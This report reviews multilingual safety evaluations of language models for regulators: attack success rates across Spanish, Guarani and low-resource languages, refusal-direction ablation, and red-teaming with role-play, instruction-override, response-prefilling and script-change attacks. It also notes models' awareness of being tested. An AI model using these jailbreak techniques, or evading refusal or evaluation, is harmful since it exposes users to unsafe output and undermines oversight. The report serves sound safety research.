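Translation quality explained only about 1% of the variation in τ. The team scored the translations with four automated measures, and the scores had a correlation of about −0.10 with τ. The square of a correlation is the share of variation it explains. Native speakers of Chinese, Thai and Bengali also rated 945 translations, and their ratings had almost no correlation with τ. Translation could still affect γ, which the 1% figure leaves out. For example, a translator who made every Javanese prompt slightly clumsy would raise γ.

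Bad translations also had a large effect on a few prompts. In Bengali, a question about stealing a car became one about warming it up. The models had less reason to refuse, and the judge still marked 57% of their responses as unsafe. This prompt accounts for seven of the 15 largest gaps the team lists, each in a different language. It also distorts one of the study's broader findings, that prompts about physical harms such as theft and weapons transfer worst. Among the 100 largest gaps, the 18 for theft have an average τ of 4.02. Without this prompt's seven entries, that average falls to about 2.1, slightly below the figure for discrimination, which the team gives as an example of a harm that transfers well.

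To look for cultural causes, native speakers examined 30 prompts that had perfect translations but very large gaps. They found a cultural or conceptual mismatch in 12. Some mentioned US Social Security numbers or the FBI, and others sounded less threatening in the second language. The native speakers did not check prompts with small gaps in the same way, so it is unclear whether 12 out of 30 is unusual.

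*The Illusion of Cross-Lingual Safety in Low-Resource Languages* (Oppong, Sahil and colleagues, 2026) tests the effect of culture more directly. Native speakers of Twi, Hausa, Amharic and Swahili corrected literal translations of harmful prompts, then rewrote them to suit local culture. The team compared the models' internal activity on the two versions. The local wording weakened the safety signal in some cases and strengthened it in others, and both versions usually produced less than 10% of the signal that English prompts did. The literal translations already showed this loss, so local wording cannot be its main cause. The study did not examine the models' responses, and its local prompts were still adaptations of existing ones.

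### Refusal as a direction inside the model

A language model turns each piece of text into a long list of numbers and updates the list layer by layer. Researchers can average these numbers over many harmful prompts, do the same for harmless prompts, and subtract:

*refusal direction = average activity on harmful prompts − average activity on harmless prompts*

A prompt's score is how far the model's internal activity lies along this direction when it processes the prompt. Work from 2024, mostly in English, found that models stop refusing harmful requests when researchers remove the activity along this direction, and start refusing harmless ones when they add it.

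Suppose harmless English prompts score 1, harmful ones score 4, and the model refuses anything above 3. In language A, harmless prompts score 0 and harmful ones score 2. The scores still separate the two groups, but the model answers every prompt because none scores above 3. In language B, both groups score 1, so the direction doesn't distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. The model refuses nothing in either language, so a tester who sees only its responses can't tell which problem it has.

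*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) looked for this direction in 14 languages, including Spanish. Removing the English direction greatly reduced refusals in the other languages too. Removing the German, Chinese or Thai direction worked about as well, and the models then typically complied with around 90% or more of harmful requests. Models therefore seem to use one refusal mechanism for many languages, which helps explain why safety training in English partly carries over.

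The team attributes the remaining failures to harmful and harmless prompts forming less distinct groups outside English. Its figures only partly support this. For Llama 8B, the separation score was 0.50 in English, 0.32 in Yoruba and 0.22 in German, yet the model complied with 83% of harmful requests in Yoruba and 3.5% in German.

The shared mechanism works less well in some languages. *Is Refusal Direction Universal across Low-Resourced Languages?* (Ivanova, 2026) repeated the experiment with one model, Qwen2.5-14B, in Belarusian, Bashkir and Tajik. Adding the English refusal direction cut compliance with harmful requests from 24% to 1% in Belarusian, but left it at 41% in Bashkir (down from 88%) and 43% in Tajik (down from 92%). Directions taken from Bashkir and Tajik had no reliable effect, even in those languages.

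### A signal too weak to trigger refusal

Two studies from 2026 examined whether failures in low-resource languages look more like language A or language B. *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures* (Aziz, Hanif and Koto, 2026) tested three open models in 23 languages. The models refused an average of 87.9% of harmful requests in ten high-resource languages, including Spanish, and 43.9% in six low-resource ones. They refused 9.8% of harmless requests in the low-resource languages. The direction from the high-resource languages still separated harmful prompts from harmless ones in the low-resource languages, but the harmful prompts scored lower on it, as in language A.

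If the signal is present but too weak, strengthening it should restore refusals. The team built a small classifier to detect harmful prompts from the model's internal activity and adjusted it with 64 examples from each low-resource language. When the classifier flagged a prompt, the system added the direction. Refusals of harmful requests rose to 67.2%, and refusals of harmless ones to only 12.7%. The remaining failures differed by model. The classifier had missed 94% of the harmful prompts that Gemma still answered. It had caught 68% of those that Qwen still answered, so in these cases Qwen answered even with the direction added.

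*Minionese* tested three open models with 7 or 8 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) in 18 languages. It used 385 harmful prompts, changing their language in four ways: ordinary translation, mixing English with a second language, writing a translation in a different script, and translating back and forth by machine. With ordinary translation, the attack success rate on Llama averaged about 8% in high-resource languages, including Spanish, but reached 97% in Zulu and 100% in Yoruba. Changing the script worked best on languages with non-Latin scripts, reaching 99% in Korean on Llama, and failed completely in French. A model that is safe in ordinary Korean can therefore be unsafe when people type Korean in Latin letters.

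The study paired each harmful prompt with a harmless one of the same structure and length, which makes it harder for a classifier to succeed by relying on style. In languages such as Hindi and Turkish, a classifier could usually still detect harm from the models' internal activity, but the signal along the refusal direction was often too weak to trigger a refusal. The study found no case in which a strong enough signal reached the refusal mechanism and the model failed to refuse, and it concluded that the mechanism is intact but not triggered.

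The lowest-resource languages looked more like language B. In Yoruba and Zulu, the classifier's accuracy was close to chance in the later layers, and Guarani had the poorest separation of all 18 languages. The models may not have understood the requests in these languages at all. *Minionese* counts every response that is not a refusal as a successful attack, and its filter for bad responses checks the language and the characters but not whether the response answers the request. Some of the apparent successes in Yoruba may therefore be confused, harmless responses.

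These internal measurements depend on the method used. Aziz and colleagues could still read harm from Swahili prompts in Qwen2.5, while Oppong and colleagues found almost none of the English signal in the same language and model family. The two teams used different prompts, layers and ways of calculating the direction. The model also may not use a signal that researchers can read. All five studies of the refusal direction examined open models, because such studies require access to a model's internal activity, which developers of closed models do not give to outsiders. Most of these models had between 7 and 14 billion parameters.

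### Safe responses that are really misunderstandings

Poor comprehension can also make a model look safer. *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety* tested comprehension by asking models to restate harmful requests in English. Four small open models identified the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0% to 48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole, depending on the language.

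The same models then answered the requests after reading a web page with harmful content. Their rate of harmful responses fell from 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. Refusals stayed at about 25% of responses while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop doesn't mean the models were safer. Excluding requests to reproduce copyrighted text, the harmful rate fell only on requests the models had failed to understand, and rose slightly, from 67.9% to 71.0%, on those they had understood.

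The four closed models understood far more, and most of their non-harmful responses were real refusals. But their rate of harmful responses rose from 46.5% in English to 67.2% in Chinese and Hindi and 60.7% in the lower-resource languages. The exact shares of refusals and failures are uncertain because an automated judge sorted the responses and no person checked its categories.

If a model gives irrelevant answers to harmless questions in a language, its low rate of unsafe responses in that language may also reflect confusion. *TukaBench* checked for this and found more off-target answers to harmless prompts in African languages than in English, but no clear difference in refusals of those prompts. Models built for a local market can have the same problem and may refuse requests because they do not understand them.

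### Weighing the explanations

Too little safety training is the best explanation for weaker safeguards in a language the model understands well. The closed models gave more harmful responses in Chinese and Hindi, two languages with plenty of text. Wang and colleagues found that Llama 8B complied with 29% of harmful requests in Korean and 25% in Japanese, but only 2.4% in Spanish. A general shortage of text does not easily explain differences between such widely used languages.

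In low-resource languages, safety training and comprehension are hard to separate. Lemofouet and colleagues report that most studies trace the problem to the first stage of training, where the data contains too little text in these languages. Safety training then has less to build on. *LSR* (2026), a safety test for West African languages, cites an earlier finding that one common form of safety training cut harmful output by about 45% in high-resource languages but only 20% in low-resource ones. Adding safety examples in Guarani may therefore achieve little until the model understands Guarani better.

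The way models split words may be part of the comprehension problem. Models read text in fragments called tokens, and they break words from poorly covered languages into more of them. *Sycophancy as a Multilingual Alignment Failure* (2026) found that two models designed to split Indian languages efficiently were no more sycophantic in those languages than in high-resource ones, but were much more sycophantic in Khmer and Lao. The paper calls this causal evidence, but the models' developers probably also trained them on more text in Indian languages, which could explain the result. Koyejo's team found no relationship between the number of tokens in a prompt and τ, but this does not rule out an effect on a whole language, which would appear in γ.

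Mistranslation explains some extreme results but little of the general pattern. The effect of cultural mismatch is harder to judge because nearly all of this evidence comes from prompts first written in English, which leave out purely local harms.

The tests by Wang and colleagues support Atil and colleagues' finding that English results predict Spanish ones fairly well for plain requests. Llama 8B complied with 1.9% of harmful requests in English and 2.4% in Spanish, Qwen 7B with 9.6% and 8.7%, and Gemma 9B with 0.4% and 2.6%. These figures could give Paraguay's regulator, whose public uses both Spanish and Guarani, some reassurance about Spanish but none about Guarani.

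## Evidence in Spanish: attacks, red-teaming and everyday questions

Atil and colleagues used an automated judge to compare English and Spanish. More recently, Ford, Van Doren and colleagues (2026), in *Same Model, Different Weakness*, sent four models the same attacks in US English and Mexican Spanish. People did the translation, and native speakers rated every response.

### The same attacks in English and Mexican Spanish

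The team works at Appen, a company that sells data annotation. It started with 363 scenarios that 26 experienced red-teamers wrote in English. Of these, 167 concerned illegal activities, 128 unethical behaviour and 68 disinformation. The most common technique, used in 127 scenarios, was role-play, which asks the model to speak as a character. Other scenarios used persuasion, told the model to ignore its instructions or not to refuse, supplied the start of the response, or added distracting noise.

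Each scenario had a text version and a version with an image. In 211 of the image versions, harmful text accompanied a harmless picture. In another 89, the harmful text was inside the picture, and 63 paired a harmful picture with a harmless or ambiguous caption. Two native speakers translated everything into Mexican Spanish, and a third checked that the translations kept the original meaning and intent. They did not adapt the scenarios to Mexican culture.

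Between October 2025 and January 2026, the team sent both versions, in both languages, to Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5, OpenAI's GPT-5, Alibaba's Qwen Omni and Mistral's Pixtral Large, and collected 2,904 responses in each language. Nine native speakers per language rated each response from 1 ("not at all harmful") to 5 ("extremely harmful") without knowing which model had written it, for a total of 52,272 ratings.

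Any rating above 1 counted as a successful attack, so even "mildly harmful" was enough. The table gives the attack success rates as percentages of ratings, not of responses. If two of the nine raters called a response mildly harmful and the other seven rated it 1, it added two successes and seven failures.

| Model | English | Mexican Spanish |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 11.3 | 11.4 |
| GPT-5 | 18.1 | 11.2 |
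| Qwen Omni | 31.2 | 35.6 |
| Pixtral Large | 50.5 | 32.0 |
| All four | 27.8 | 22.6 |

On average, the attacks worked less often in Spanish. The drop was large for GPT-5 and Pixtral Large, while attacks on Claude Sonnet 4.5 succeeded at almost the same rate in both languages. Claude and GPT-5 were level in Spanish, but a buyer who saw only the English results would consider Claude safer.

Ford and colleagues also report progress since the previous generation of models, which the company had tested on the same scenarios in English. For example, they say the rate for OpenAI's model fell from 19.2% to 14.7%, but the 14.7% averages English and Spanish. In English alone, GPT-5's rate was 18.1%, barely an improvement. Pixtral's rate in English fell from 62.4% to 50.5%, not to the reported 41.2%.

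### How firm the change of rank is

Pixtral Large was the most vulnerable model in English, with a rate 19 percentage points above Qwen Omni's. In Spanish the order of the two reversed, and Qwen Omni's rate was 3.6 points higher. Ford and colleagues conclude that no single correction can turn English scores into Spanish ones, because subtracting five points from every model's rate, or multiplying every rate by 0.8, would keep the models in their English order.

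The disappearance of a 19-point gap supports that conclusion. The new ranking is less certain. Each model gave 726 responses per language, so 3.6 points is about 26 responses. The team's statistical model allows for differences between prompts and between raters but not between individual responses, so it treats nine people's reactions to one response as largely separate evidence. This makes small differences look more certain than they are. Even so, its estimate of how much more harmful Qwen Omni's responses were in Spanish is consistent with no difference. The evidence that Pixtral Large did better in Spanish is stronger than the evidence that Qwen Omni did worse.

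Different people rated the English and Spanish responses, so a more tolerant Mexican panel could also have lowered the Spanish rates. The team points out that this could not have reversed the models' order if the panel was equally lenient towards every model, but it may not have been. American raters agreed with one another on only 52% of Pixtral Large's English responses, compared with 71% of Qwen Omni's. If Pixtral Large produced more borderline responses, a slightly more tolerant panel would lower its rate the most. This could explain part of Pixtral Large's drop, though not Qwen Omni's rise. Having bilingual raters score responses in both languages could settle the question.

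### Verbal and visual attacks

The paper's main claim is that verbal attacks such as role-play were less effective in Spanish than in English, while attacks with harmful pictures were more effective. It compares attacks by their odds of success, meaning the number of successes divided by the number of failures. In English, the odds for role-play were 3.2 times those for added noise, but in Spanish they were only 1.5 times as high. Compared with text placed inside a picture, the odds for harmful pictures rose from 1.4 times as high in English to 2.2 times as high in Spanish.

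Each ratio compares one attack with another in the same language, so a higher ratio in Spanish does not mean that harmful pictures worked more often in Spanish than in English. For example, if text inside a picture had succeeded 20% of the time in English and 12% in Spanish, the published ratios would mean that harmful pictures had succeeded about 26% of the time in English and 23% in Spanish. The paper gives no success rates for harmful pictures alone, but the average for all attacks with images fell from 26.7% in English to about 22% in Spanish. The success rate of harmful pictures may simply have fallen less than that of the other image attacks.

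Ford and colleagues attribute the pattern to safety training. They argue that developers train models on feedback about English responses, which makes them sensitive to how jailbreaks are phrased in English, while images depend less on language. But if models had learned to recognise jailbreaks in English and not in Spanish, verbal attacks should have worked better in Spanish, and on average they worked less well.

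A simpler explanation is that the attacks lost force in translation. Red-teamers wrote and refined them in English, and a persuasive speech or an invented character can be less effective in another language even when the translation is accurate. The team rejects this explanation, arguing that a cultural mismatch would weaken all attacks equally. There is little reason to expect that, because translators had to rewrite the whole of a role-play prompt but only the caption of a harmful picture. The team also acknowledges in the paper's list of limitations that translation may have affected some techniques more than others.

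Testing the two explanations would require attacks that Mexican red-teamers wrote from scratch. Even then, researchers could not identify the process inside the model from its responses alone. The paper recommends that developers hire native speakers to attack models and rate the responses before release. Its results support that advice, but Appen has a commercial interest in it. The company has published its ratings and analysis scripts, so other researchers can check the work.

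### Fifteen thousand machine-translated prompts

Human translation and rating limit the size of a test. In *LLMs Lost in Translation*, Friedrich, Tedeschi and colleagues (2024) automated both steps to build M-ALERT, which has about 15,000 prompts in each of five languages: English, Spanish, French, German and Italian. Several machine translation systems translated each prompt, and software kept the version with the best quality score. Llama Guard 3, a moderation model from Meta, then judged whether each response was safe.

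For five of the models, the table shows the percentage of responses judged safe, first across all 32 categories of harm and then for propaganda alone.

| Model | All, English | All, Spanish | Propaganda, English | Propaganda, Spanish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 97.8 | 95.9 | 46.5 | 62.5 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 97.2 | 99.1 | 55.1 | 97.8 |
| Mistral Small | 93.5 | 96.9 | 46.5 | 90.7 |
| QwQ 32B | 97.6 | 97.9 | 91.6 | 99.7 |
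| Aya 23 8B | 68.8 | 64.4 | 50.7 | 60.2 |

Three of the five models were safer in Spanish than in English and two were less safe, with overall differences of less than five points. Propaganda accounts for much of the Spanish advantage, because the overall score gives each category equal weight. Without that category, Llama 3.1's Spanish advantage would shrink from 1.9 points to about 0.5, and QwQ's would disappear. The cause of the propaganda gap is unclear. The prompts may have become milder in translation, or Llama Guard 3 may flag propaganda more readily in English.

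A model's overall Spanish score can also be high even when it does poorly on one category. Llama 3.1 had the best Spanish score in the table, but its share of safe responses to prompts about kidnapping fell from 98.5% in English to 86.6% in Spanish. A regulator concerned about a particular crime would need the results for that category. The models tested date from 2025 or earlier. The team also cut off each response after 200 tokens, roughly 150 English words, so the judge never saw any harmful material that would have come later.

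### Spain's public models

Spain's government funds ALIA, a family of open models that the Barcelona Supercomputing Center builds for Spanish and the country's other official languages, including Catalan, Basque and Galician. The early models are called Salamandra. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) tested the 7-billion-parameter model in English, Spanish and Catalan, using 500 prompts from each of three collections of attacks. The model generated three responses to each prompt, and Llama Guard 3 was again the judge.

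Attacks on Salamandra generally succeeded about as often in Spanish as in English, or less often. When the team ran the same test on Aya 23 8B, a multilingual model of similar size from Cohere, attacks succeeded more often in Spanish, which is consistent with that model's lower Spanish score on M-ALERT. Salamandra was weak in every language, with success rates that reached 86% for prompts about defamation and child sexual exploitation and were between 40% and 60% for violent crime, non-violent crime, self-harm and sexual content. The team had not yet trained it on human preferences, the stage at which models learn most refusals. Because Salamandra had few safeguards in English, its similar rates in Spanish are not evidence that safeguards transfer.

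The Catalan results are the least reliable. Meta did not train Llama Guard 3 on Catalan, and the team found that it had marked some harmful Catalan prompts as safe, a mistake it made less often in Spanish. The attack success rate in Catalan may be too low as a result. The centre later built its own moderation model for the three languages. According to the Barcelona Supercomputing Center's *Salamandra-7b-instruct-guard* model card, this model scored 0.80 out of 1 at separating safe from unsafe content, compared with 0.72 for Llama Guard 3. The test came from the centre's own collection, which gives the centre's model an advantage.

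The prompts had problems too. One of the three collections was the set of native prompts that Peppin and colleagues describe, yet the Barcelona team, which includes many native Spanish speakers, found wrong articles, genders and prepositions in the Spanish prompts. Testers who buy or borrow "native" prompts should have local speakers read them first.

In December 2025 the Spanish government released an instruction-following version of a larger model, ALIA 40B. In *The Government gives new impetus to ALIA* (2025), the government describes the model as adapted to Spanish sociocultural characteristics. The Barcelona Supercomputing Center has since given it safety training that reverses the usual imbalance towards English. The centre's *ALIA-40b-instruct-2606* model card lists 18,033 safety training prompts, of which 5,875 were in Spanish, 5,397 in Catalan and 1,867 in English.

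The centre reports an average attack success rate of 4.5% for ALIA across Spanish, Catalan, English, Basque and Galician, using attacks written by its own annotators. It does not give the rate for each language, so one language could have a much higher rate than the others. For example, four languages at 2% and one at 14.5% would produce the same average. The figure is also less independent because DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model, judged the test after rating the responses used to train ALIA. The training therefore pushed ALIA towards responses that DeepSeek-V3 rates highly. The 4.5% cannot be compared with Salamandra's earlier rates because both the prompts and the judge were different.

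### Two red-teaming sessions in February 2025

*Red Teaming Contemporary AI Models* (Romero-Arjona, Valle and colleagues, 2025) describes a less scripted test. In two three-hour sessions, ten people from the universities of Seville and Mondragon tried to draw biased or unsafe responses from OpenAI's o3-mini, DeepSeek R1 and the same 7-billion-parameter Salamandra. They changed their approach as each conversation developed, and stopped when the model failed or when they judged its response appropriate. Of 670 conversations, 254 (38%) ended in a failure.

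| Model and language | Bias failures | Safety failures |
|---|---|---|
| o3-mini, Spanish | 27 of 125 (22%) | 73 of 208 (35%) |
| DeepSeek R1, Spanish | 3 of 27 (11%) | 14 of 30 (47%) |
| Salamandra, Spanish | 34 of 87 (39%) | 39 of 72 (54%) |
| Salamandra, Basque | 24 of 44 (55%) | 30 of 36 (83%) |

In these sessions, Spanish speakers with no special access got unsafe responses from widely used models within minutes. Nobody ran the same sessions in English, so the results do not show whether using Spanish made this easier. The failure rates also do not estimate how often an ordinary user would get an unsafe response, because the participants were looking for failures.

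The comparison between models is rough. DeepSeek's servers were overloaded for much of both sessions, which left only 60 conversations with R1. With 14 failures in 30 safety conversations, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 30% to 64%, so R1 may have been no worse than o3-mini. All ten participants worked in Spanish but only three in Basque, so the higher Basque rates could partly reflect who did the testing. A second person reviewed every conversation marked as a failure and nearly always agreed, but no similar review is reported for those marked as appropriate, and any missed failures would make the true rates higher.

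These limits apply to most red-teaming. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), the make-up of the team, its instructions, the number of rounds and the model's access to tools can change the results significantly, and a team that finds no problem has not shown that the risk is low. A regulator could use a session like this one to find problems to test for, then measure how often each one occurs with a fixed set of prompts.

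### Bias and accuracy in ordinary questions

Most Spanish speakers who use these models ask ordinary questions, and a wrong answer can hurt them even if it looks harmless. Voting is compulsory for most adults in Peru and voluntary in Colombia. A chatbot that tells a Peruvian that voting is optional could cause them to be fined, but a test of refusals would not detect the error. Measuring such errors requires a list of correct answers for each country, so accuracy needs a separate test from safety.

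The Seville and Mondragon sessions included a few political conversations in Spanish. Romero-Arjona and colleagues report that Salamandra appeared to favour the defunct Spanish party Ciudadanos, described corruption cases differently depending on which of the two main parties was involved, and sometimes made unproven criminal accusations against the government. DeepSeek R1 censored discussion of Chinese government policy, and o3-mini's answers were hostile to Donald Trump and contained some factual errors. These examples include three separate problems: accusations that may be false and defamatory, bias towards a party, and censorship. The team had too few such conversations to say how common each problem is.

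The Barcelona team measured bias in ordinary questions more systematically. It translated an English test called BBQ and adapted it to stereotypes common in Spain. Each question describes people from different social groups and asks which of them did something. In half of the design the text does not contain the answer, so the model should choose "unknown". The team then calculated a bias score:

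*bias score = (stereotyped answers − answers against the stereotype) ÷ all questions without enough information*

If a model gave 40 stereotyped answers and 18 answers against the stereotype to 100 such questions, its score would be 0.22. The instruction-following Salamandra 7B scored 0.22 on the Spanish test and 0.15 on the English original. When the text did contain the answer, its accuracy differed less, at 88% in Spanish and 92% in English. A developer who reported only this accuracy would therefore miss the larger difference in bias. The questions in the two tests are not identical, however, so the adaptation to Spain may explain some of the higher bias score in Spanish.

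### Which Spanish a test uses

A result for "Spanish" usually comes from one variety of the language. Ford and colleagues used Mexican Spanish, the Seville and Mondragon participants were based in Spain, and machine translation produces a variety that the tester may not have chosen. Everyday words, including words for dangerous things, differ between countries. A *pito* is usually a whistle in Spain but can be a cannabis joint in Chile. A model that has learned only the first meaning could misinterpret a Chilean teenager who asks whether it is safe to drive after a *pito*.

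Kawasaki (2026), in *Digital Linguistic Bias in Spanish*, tested how well three OpenAI models know such differences. The reference was a database in which local linguists had marked the main words for 934 things in 21 countries and territories. In one format, the model saw all the words for a thing and had to pick those that people in a given country would normally use. The score measures how far the model's list overlaps with the linguists' list, after a correction for lucky guesses:

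*overlap = words on both lists ÷ words on either list*

*adjusted score = (overlap − overlap expected by chance) ÷ (1 − overlap expected by chance)*

For "car", the database has six words and marks three of them, *auto*, *automóvil* and *coche*, as the main ones in Argentina. If a model picks *auto* and *coche*, the overlap is 2 ÷ 3, or 0.67. Two random picks would overlap by about 0.25 on average, so the adjusted score is (0.67 − 0.25) ÷ 0.75, or about 0.56. A perfect list scores 1 and a list no better than chance scores 0.

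GPT-5.1, the best model in this format, averaged 0.51 for Spain, 0.45 for Argentina, 0.38 for Mexico, 0.32 for Peru and 0.29 for Colombia. Chile came last, at 0.14. The cause is probably not a shortage of Chilean web text, since Chile has some of the most among the countries tested. Equatorial Guinea has the least but came third, probably because its vocabulary is close to Spain's. Adding more Chilean web pages to the training data might not solve the problem.

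Part of Chile's low score may come from the database. It marks *carro* and *coche* as the main Chilean words for "car", so GPT-5.1 got no credit for choosing *auto*, *automóvil* and *máquina*, even though *auto* is the everyday word in Chile. Kawasaki notes a possible mismatch between the linguists' descriptions and the Spanish that Chileans write online, and leaves the result for further study. In an earlier test with only 30 items, models did worst on the Spanish of the Andes, Mexico and Central America. The ranking of varieties may therefore depend on the words chosen, but in both tests models did better on the Spanish of Spain than on most other varieties.

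Vocabulary scores give a Chilean regulator a reason to doubt that a test in Castilian, the Spanish of Spain, covers Chile, although they do not measure how often a model responds unsafely. A model could refuse a harmful request in Castilian but fail to recognise the same request as harmful in Chilean slang. It could also misread a harmless Chilean question and refuse it. The regulator could check this cheaply by asking Chilean speakers to reword a sample of the harmful and harmless Castilian prompts, then running both versions several times on the same model.

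## Which languages and risks the existing tests cover

A regulator can reword Castilian prompts for Chilean users only if a set of Castilian prompts already exists. Four reviews have counted published research. Those by Yong and colleagues and by Lemofouet and colleagues mostly counted papers. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026) and *Evaluating Multilingual Safety Benchmarks for Low-Resource Languages in the Majority World* (Mustafa and Wu, 2026) looked more closely at the tests.

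| Review | Where the team looked | What remained after screening | Translated or native prompts | Spanish and Portuguese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yong and colleagues | Computational linguistics papers from 2020–2024 with "safe" or "safety" in the abstract | About 210 papers | No count | Spanish mostly in papers on many languages |
| Krasnodębska and colleagues | Google Scholar, an earlier review's references and an AI search tool | 43 studies from 2021–2025 | No overall count | 16 datasets with Spanish, 11 with Portuguese |
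| Mustafa and Wu | Conferences, preprint servers, government and industry reports | 37 benchmarks from 2019–2026, 27 of them on safety | 8 native, 2 translated, 2 machine-generated, 25 mixed | Benchmarks specific to them test only ability |
| Lemofouet and colleagues | Three databases of research papers | 50 studies | No count | No count |

All four review teams probably missed some work in Spanish and Portuguese. Lemofouet and colleagues reviewed only studies in English, and Mustafa and Wu acknowledge that work in other languages or regional venues may be underrepresented. A test that a Brazilian university described only in Portuguese might not appear in any of the reviews.

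The search terms also shaped the counts. Yong and colleagues started with nearly 300 papers, but 28% of them were unrelated to the safety of language models. Their search would also miss a study of insults in Spanish whose abstract never used "safe" or "safety". Lemofouet and colleagues found about 1,500 papers, used software and then a language model to cut these to 70, and chose the final 50 by hand. Their search named Hausa, Swahili, Yoruba and Amharic but no Latin American language, so a regulator can learn little about Quechua or Guarani from their finding that African languages have fewer safety tests than the languages of other multilingual regions.

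Krasnodębska and colleagues give the most detailed count of datasets by language. The datasets they counted cover 111 languages, led by Chinese (22 datasets), French (19) and Italian (18). Spanish comes fourth, though it has far more speakers than Italian. About 90% of the datasets include at least one language from the group with the most digital text, and 7.7% include one from the group with almost none.

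### Spanish and Portuguese

All 16 datasets that include Spanish also cover other languages, while Chinese has several datasets of its own. This may be partly because the team left out papers on a single language, on the grounds that they resembled the others, although ten single-language datasets still appear in its counts. All 11 datasets that include Portuguese also include Spanish, so a regulator in Brazil can use only some of the tests available to one in Mexico. The team counted Brazilian and European Portuguese as one language because some papers do not name the variety.

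According to the team's descriptions, five of the 16 Spanish datasets rely entirely on machine translation, including M-ALERT, the test by Friedrich and colleagues. The team classes three others as handwritten, including the native prompts in which the Barcelona team found grammatical errors. Of the 11 Portuguese datasets, four rely entirely on machine translation and only one is handwritten. The handwritten one is a 2021 test of whether models complete sentences in hurtful ways.

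Regulators cannot use all of these datasets. Four of the Spanish ones were never released, and a fifth is shared by email under a research-only licence. That leaves 11 Spanish and eight Portuguese datasets with public links.

Of the 37 benchmarks Mustafa and Wu reviewed, four focus on Spanish, Portuguese or the languages of Latin America, and all four test ability. One of them, La Leaderboard, covers varieties of Spanish and other languages of Spain and Latin America. The reviewers gave it their top score for involving native speakers throughout its design. So researchers in the region have already organised the kind of collaboration that a native safety test requires.

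### How much of the material is translated

Mustafa and Wu call translation from English the dominant method, yet they class only two of the 37 benchmarks as fully translated. The count is low because they class 25 as mixed, a category that includes benchmarks with very little native material. They class MultiJail as mixed, although all its non-English prompts are translations. They also class PolyGuard as mixed, and 77% of its 1.91 million examples are machine translations.

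Seven of the 27 safety benchmarks received the top score for native material, as did only one ability benchmark, a test of cultural expressiveness in Latin America. These scores are uncertain. When a second reviewer independently scored 12 of the 37 benchmarks, agreement on native material was only 0.21, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement. The reviewers then sharpened their definitions and rescored all 37 but did not measure agreement again.

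Native material can also represent a language unevenly. AraSafe, a test in Arabic, drew on 110 native speakers from eight countries, but about two thirds came from Egypt. A "native Spanish" test could have the same problem if most of its writers came from Spain. Good local material is expensive, too. RTP-LX, a test of toxic language in 28 languages that include Spanish and Portuguese, paid professionals between $19 and $54 an hour to adapt its prompts.

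### Risks with few tests outside English

The reviews show larger gaps between risks than between major languages.

| What the test measures | Coverage |
|---|---|
| Toxic language | The most common subject in Krasnodębska and colleagues' review |
| Resistance to attacks | 30% of the datasets in the same review explicitly include adversarial prompts |
| Harmless prompts refused or flagged | Measured systematically by 5 of Mustafa and Wu's 27 safety benchmarks |
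| Dialects and mixed languages | A central part of 3 of the 27 |
| Images or speech | Included in 3 of all 37 benchmarks |
| Help with weapons or serious hacking | Especially concentrated in English, according to the Frontier Model Forum |
| Deceiving users or overstepping instructions | Not among the 17 harm categories that Krasnodębska and colleagues compiled |

Even the five benchmarks that measure refusals or flags of harmless prompts would be of limited use to a Spanish-speaking regulator. One covers only English. RTP-LX covers Spanish, but it measures how often automated judges flag harmless text, not how often a chatbot refuses harmless requests. CSRT, another of the five, shows why these measurements matter, because a filter that blocks most harmless questions could look excellent in a test that used only harmful prompts. CSRT tested filters that block statistically unusual text,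 on the assumption that attacks look unusual. They blocked 87.1% of harmless questions in Bengali and 97.9% of those that mixed languages.

Two of the three benchmarks that focus on dialects or mixed languages come from Singapore, where many people mix English, Malay, Chinese and Tamil. These two would not help a regulator in Paraguay test models in the mix of Guarani and Spanish that many people there speak.

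The reviews can also give a false impression of how many alignment evaluations exist. Researchers often use "safety alignment" to mean training a model to refuse harmful requests, as Lemofouet and colleagues do. Yong and colleagues found one of the largest gaps between English and other languages in a category they call "LLM alignment". That category includes training methods and papers that span several safety topics, so it does not show how many researchers tested models for deception or sabotage.

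Krasnodębska and colleagues compiled their harm categories from the studies they reviewed. Their deception category covers people who use a model to run scams. They searched for terms such as "toxicity detection" and "harm prevention", and the studies they reviewed end in June 2025, so they would have missed many alignment evaluations. For example, the six-language experiment by Truong and colleagues came later. It included Spanish but tested only one model. The tests of sycophancy cover a narrower problem, and the joint government tests of AI agents mainly concern other risks.

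Tests of whether a model's values stay the same across languages are slightly more common in the review. Two datasets examine values directly. MultiTP presents moral dilemmas about whom to save and includes Spanish and Portuguese, while CIVICS uses statements on social issues and includes French, Italian and German. Such tests can show whether a model's stated moral choices change with the language, but not whether it would mislead its user or ignore an instruction while carrying out a task.

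This gap matters more as developers come to rely on alignment. OpenAI's system card for GPT-6 Astra describes alignment as the company's main way of preventing misaligned behaviour. OpenAI also monitors the model whenever outside customers use it with tools, and acknowledges that a model's awareness of being tested limits what alignment evaluations can show. A regulator in Colombia would need to know whether the evaluations and the monitoring work when the user, the documents and the model's own notes are all in Spanish.

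### Weapons and hacking

The Frontier Model Forum's brief of July 2026 explains why tests for the most serious risks are hard to extend to other languages. It recommends measuring uplift, which is how much a model adds to what a person could do without it:

*uplift = success rate with the model − success rate without the model*

Suppose 20% of English-speaking volunteers complete a harmless practice task with a search engine alone, and 30% complete it when they also have a chatbot. The uplift is 10 percentage points. In another language, where a search finds less useful material, the rates might be 5% and 25%. The uplift is then 20 points, even though fewer volunteers succeed with the chatbot than in English. A tester who reused the English baseline of 20% would calculate an uplift of only 5 points. For this reason, the Forum recommends a separate baseline for each language, based on what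 people can find by searching in it.

An English test can also miss dangerous knowledge that is available mainly in another language. The same response can be more dangerous in one country than in another, for example where the law does little to restrict access to biological materials.

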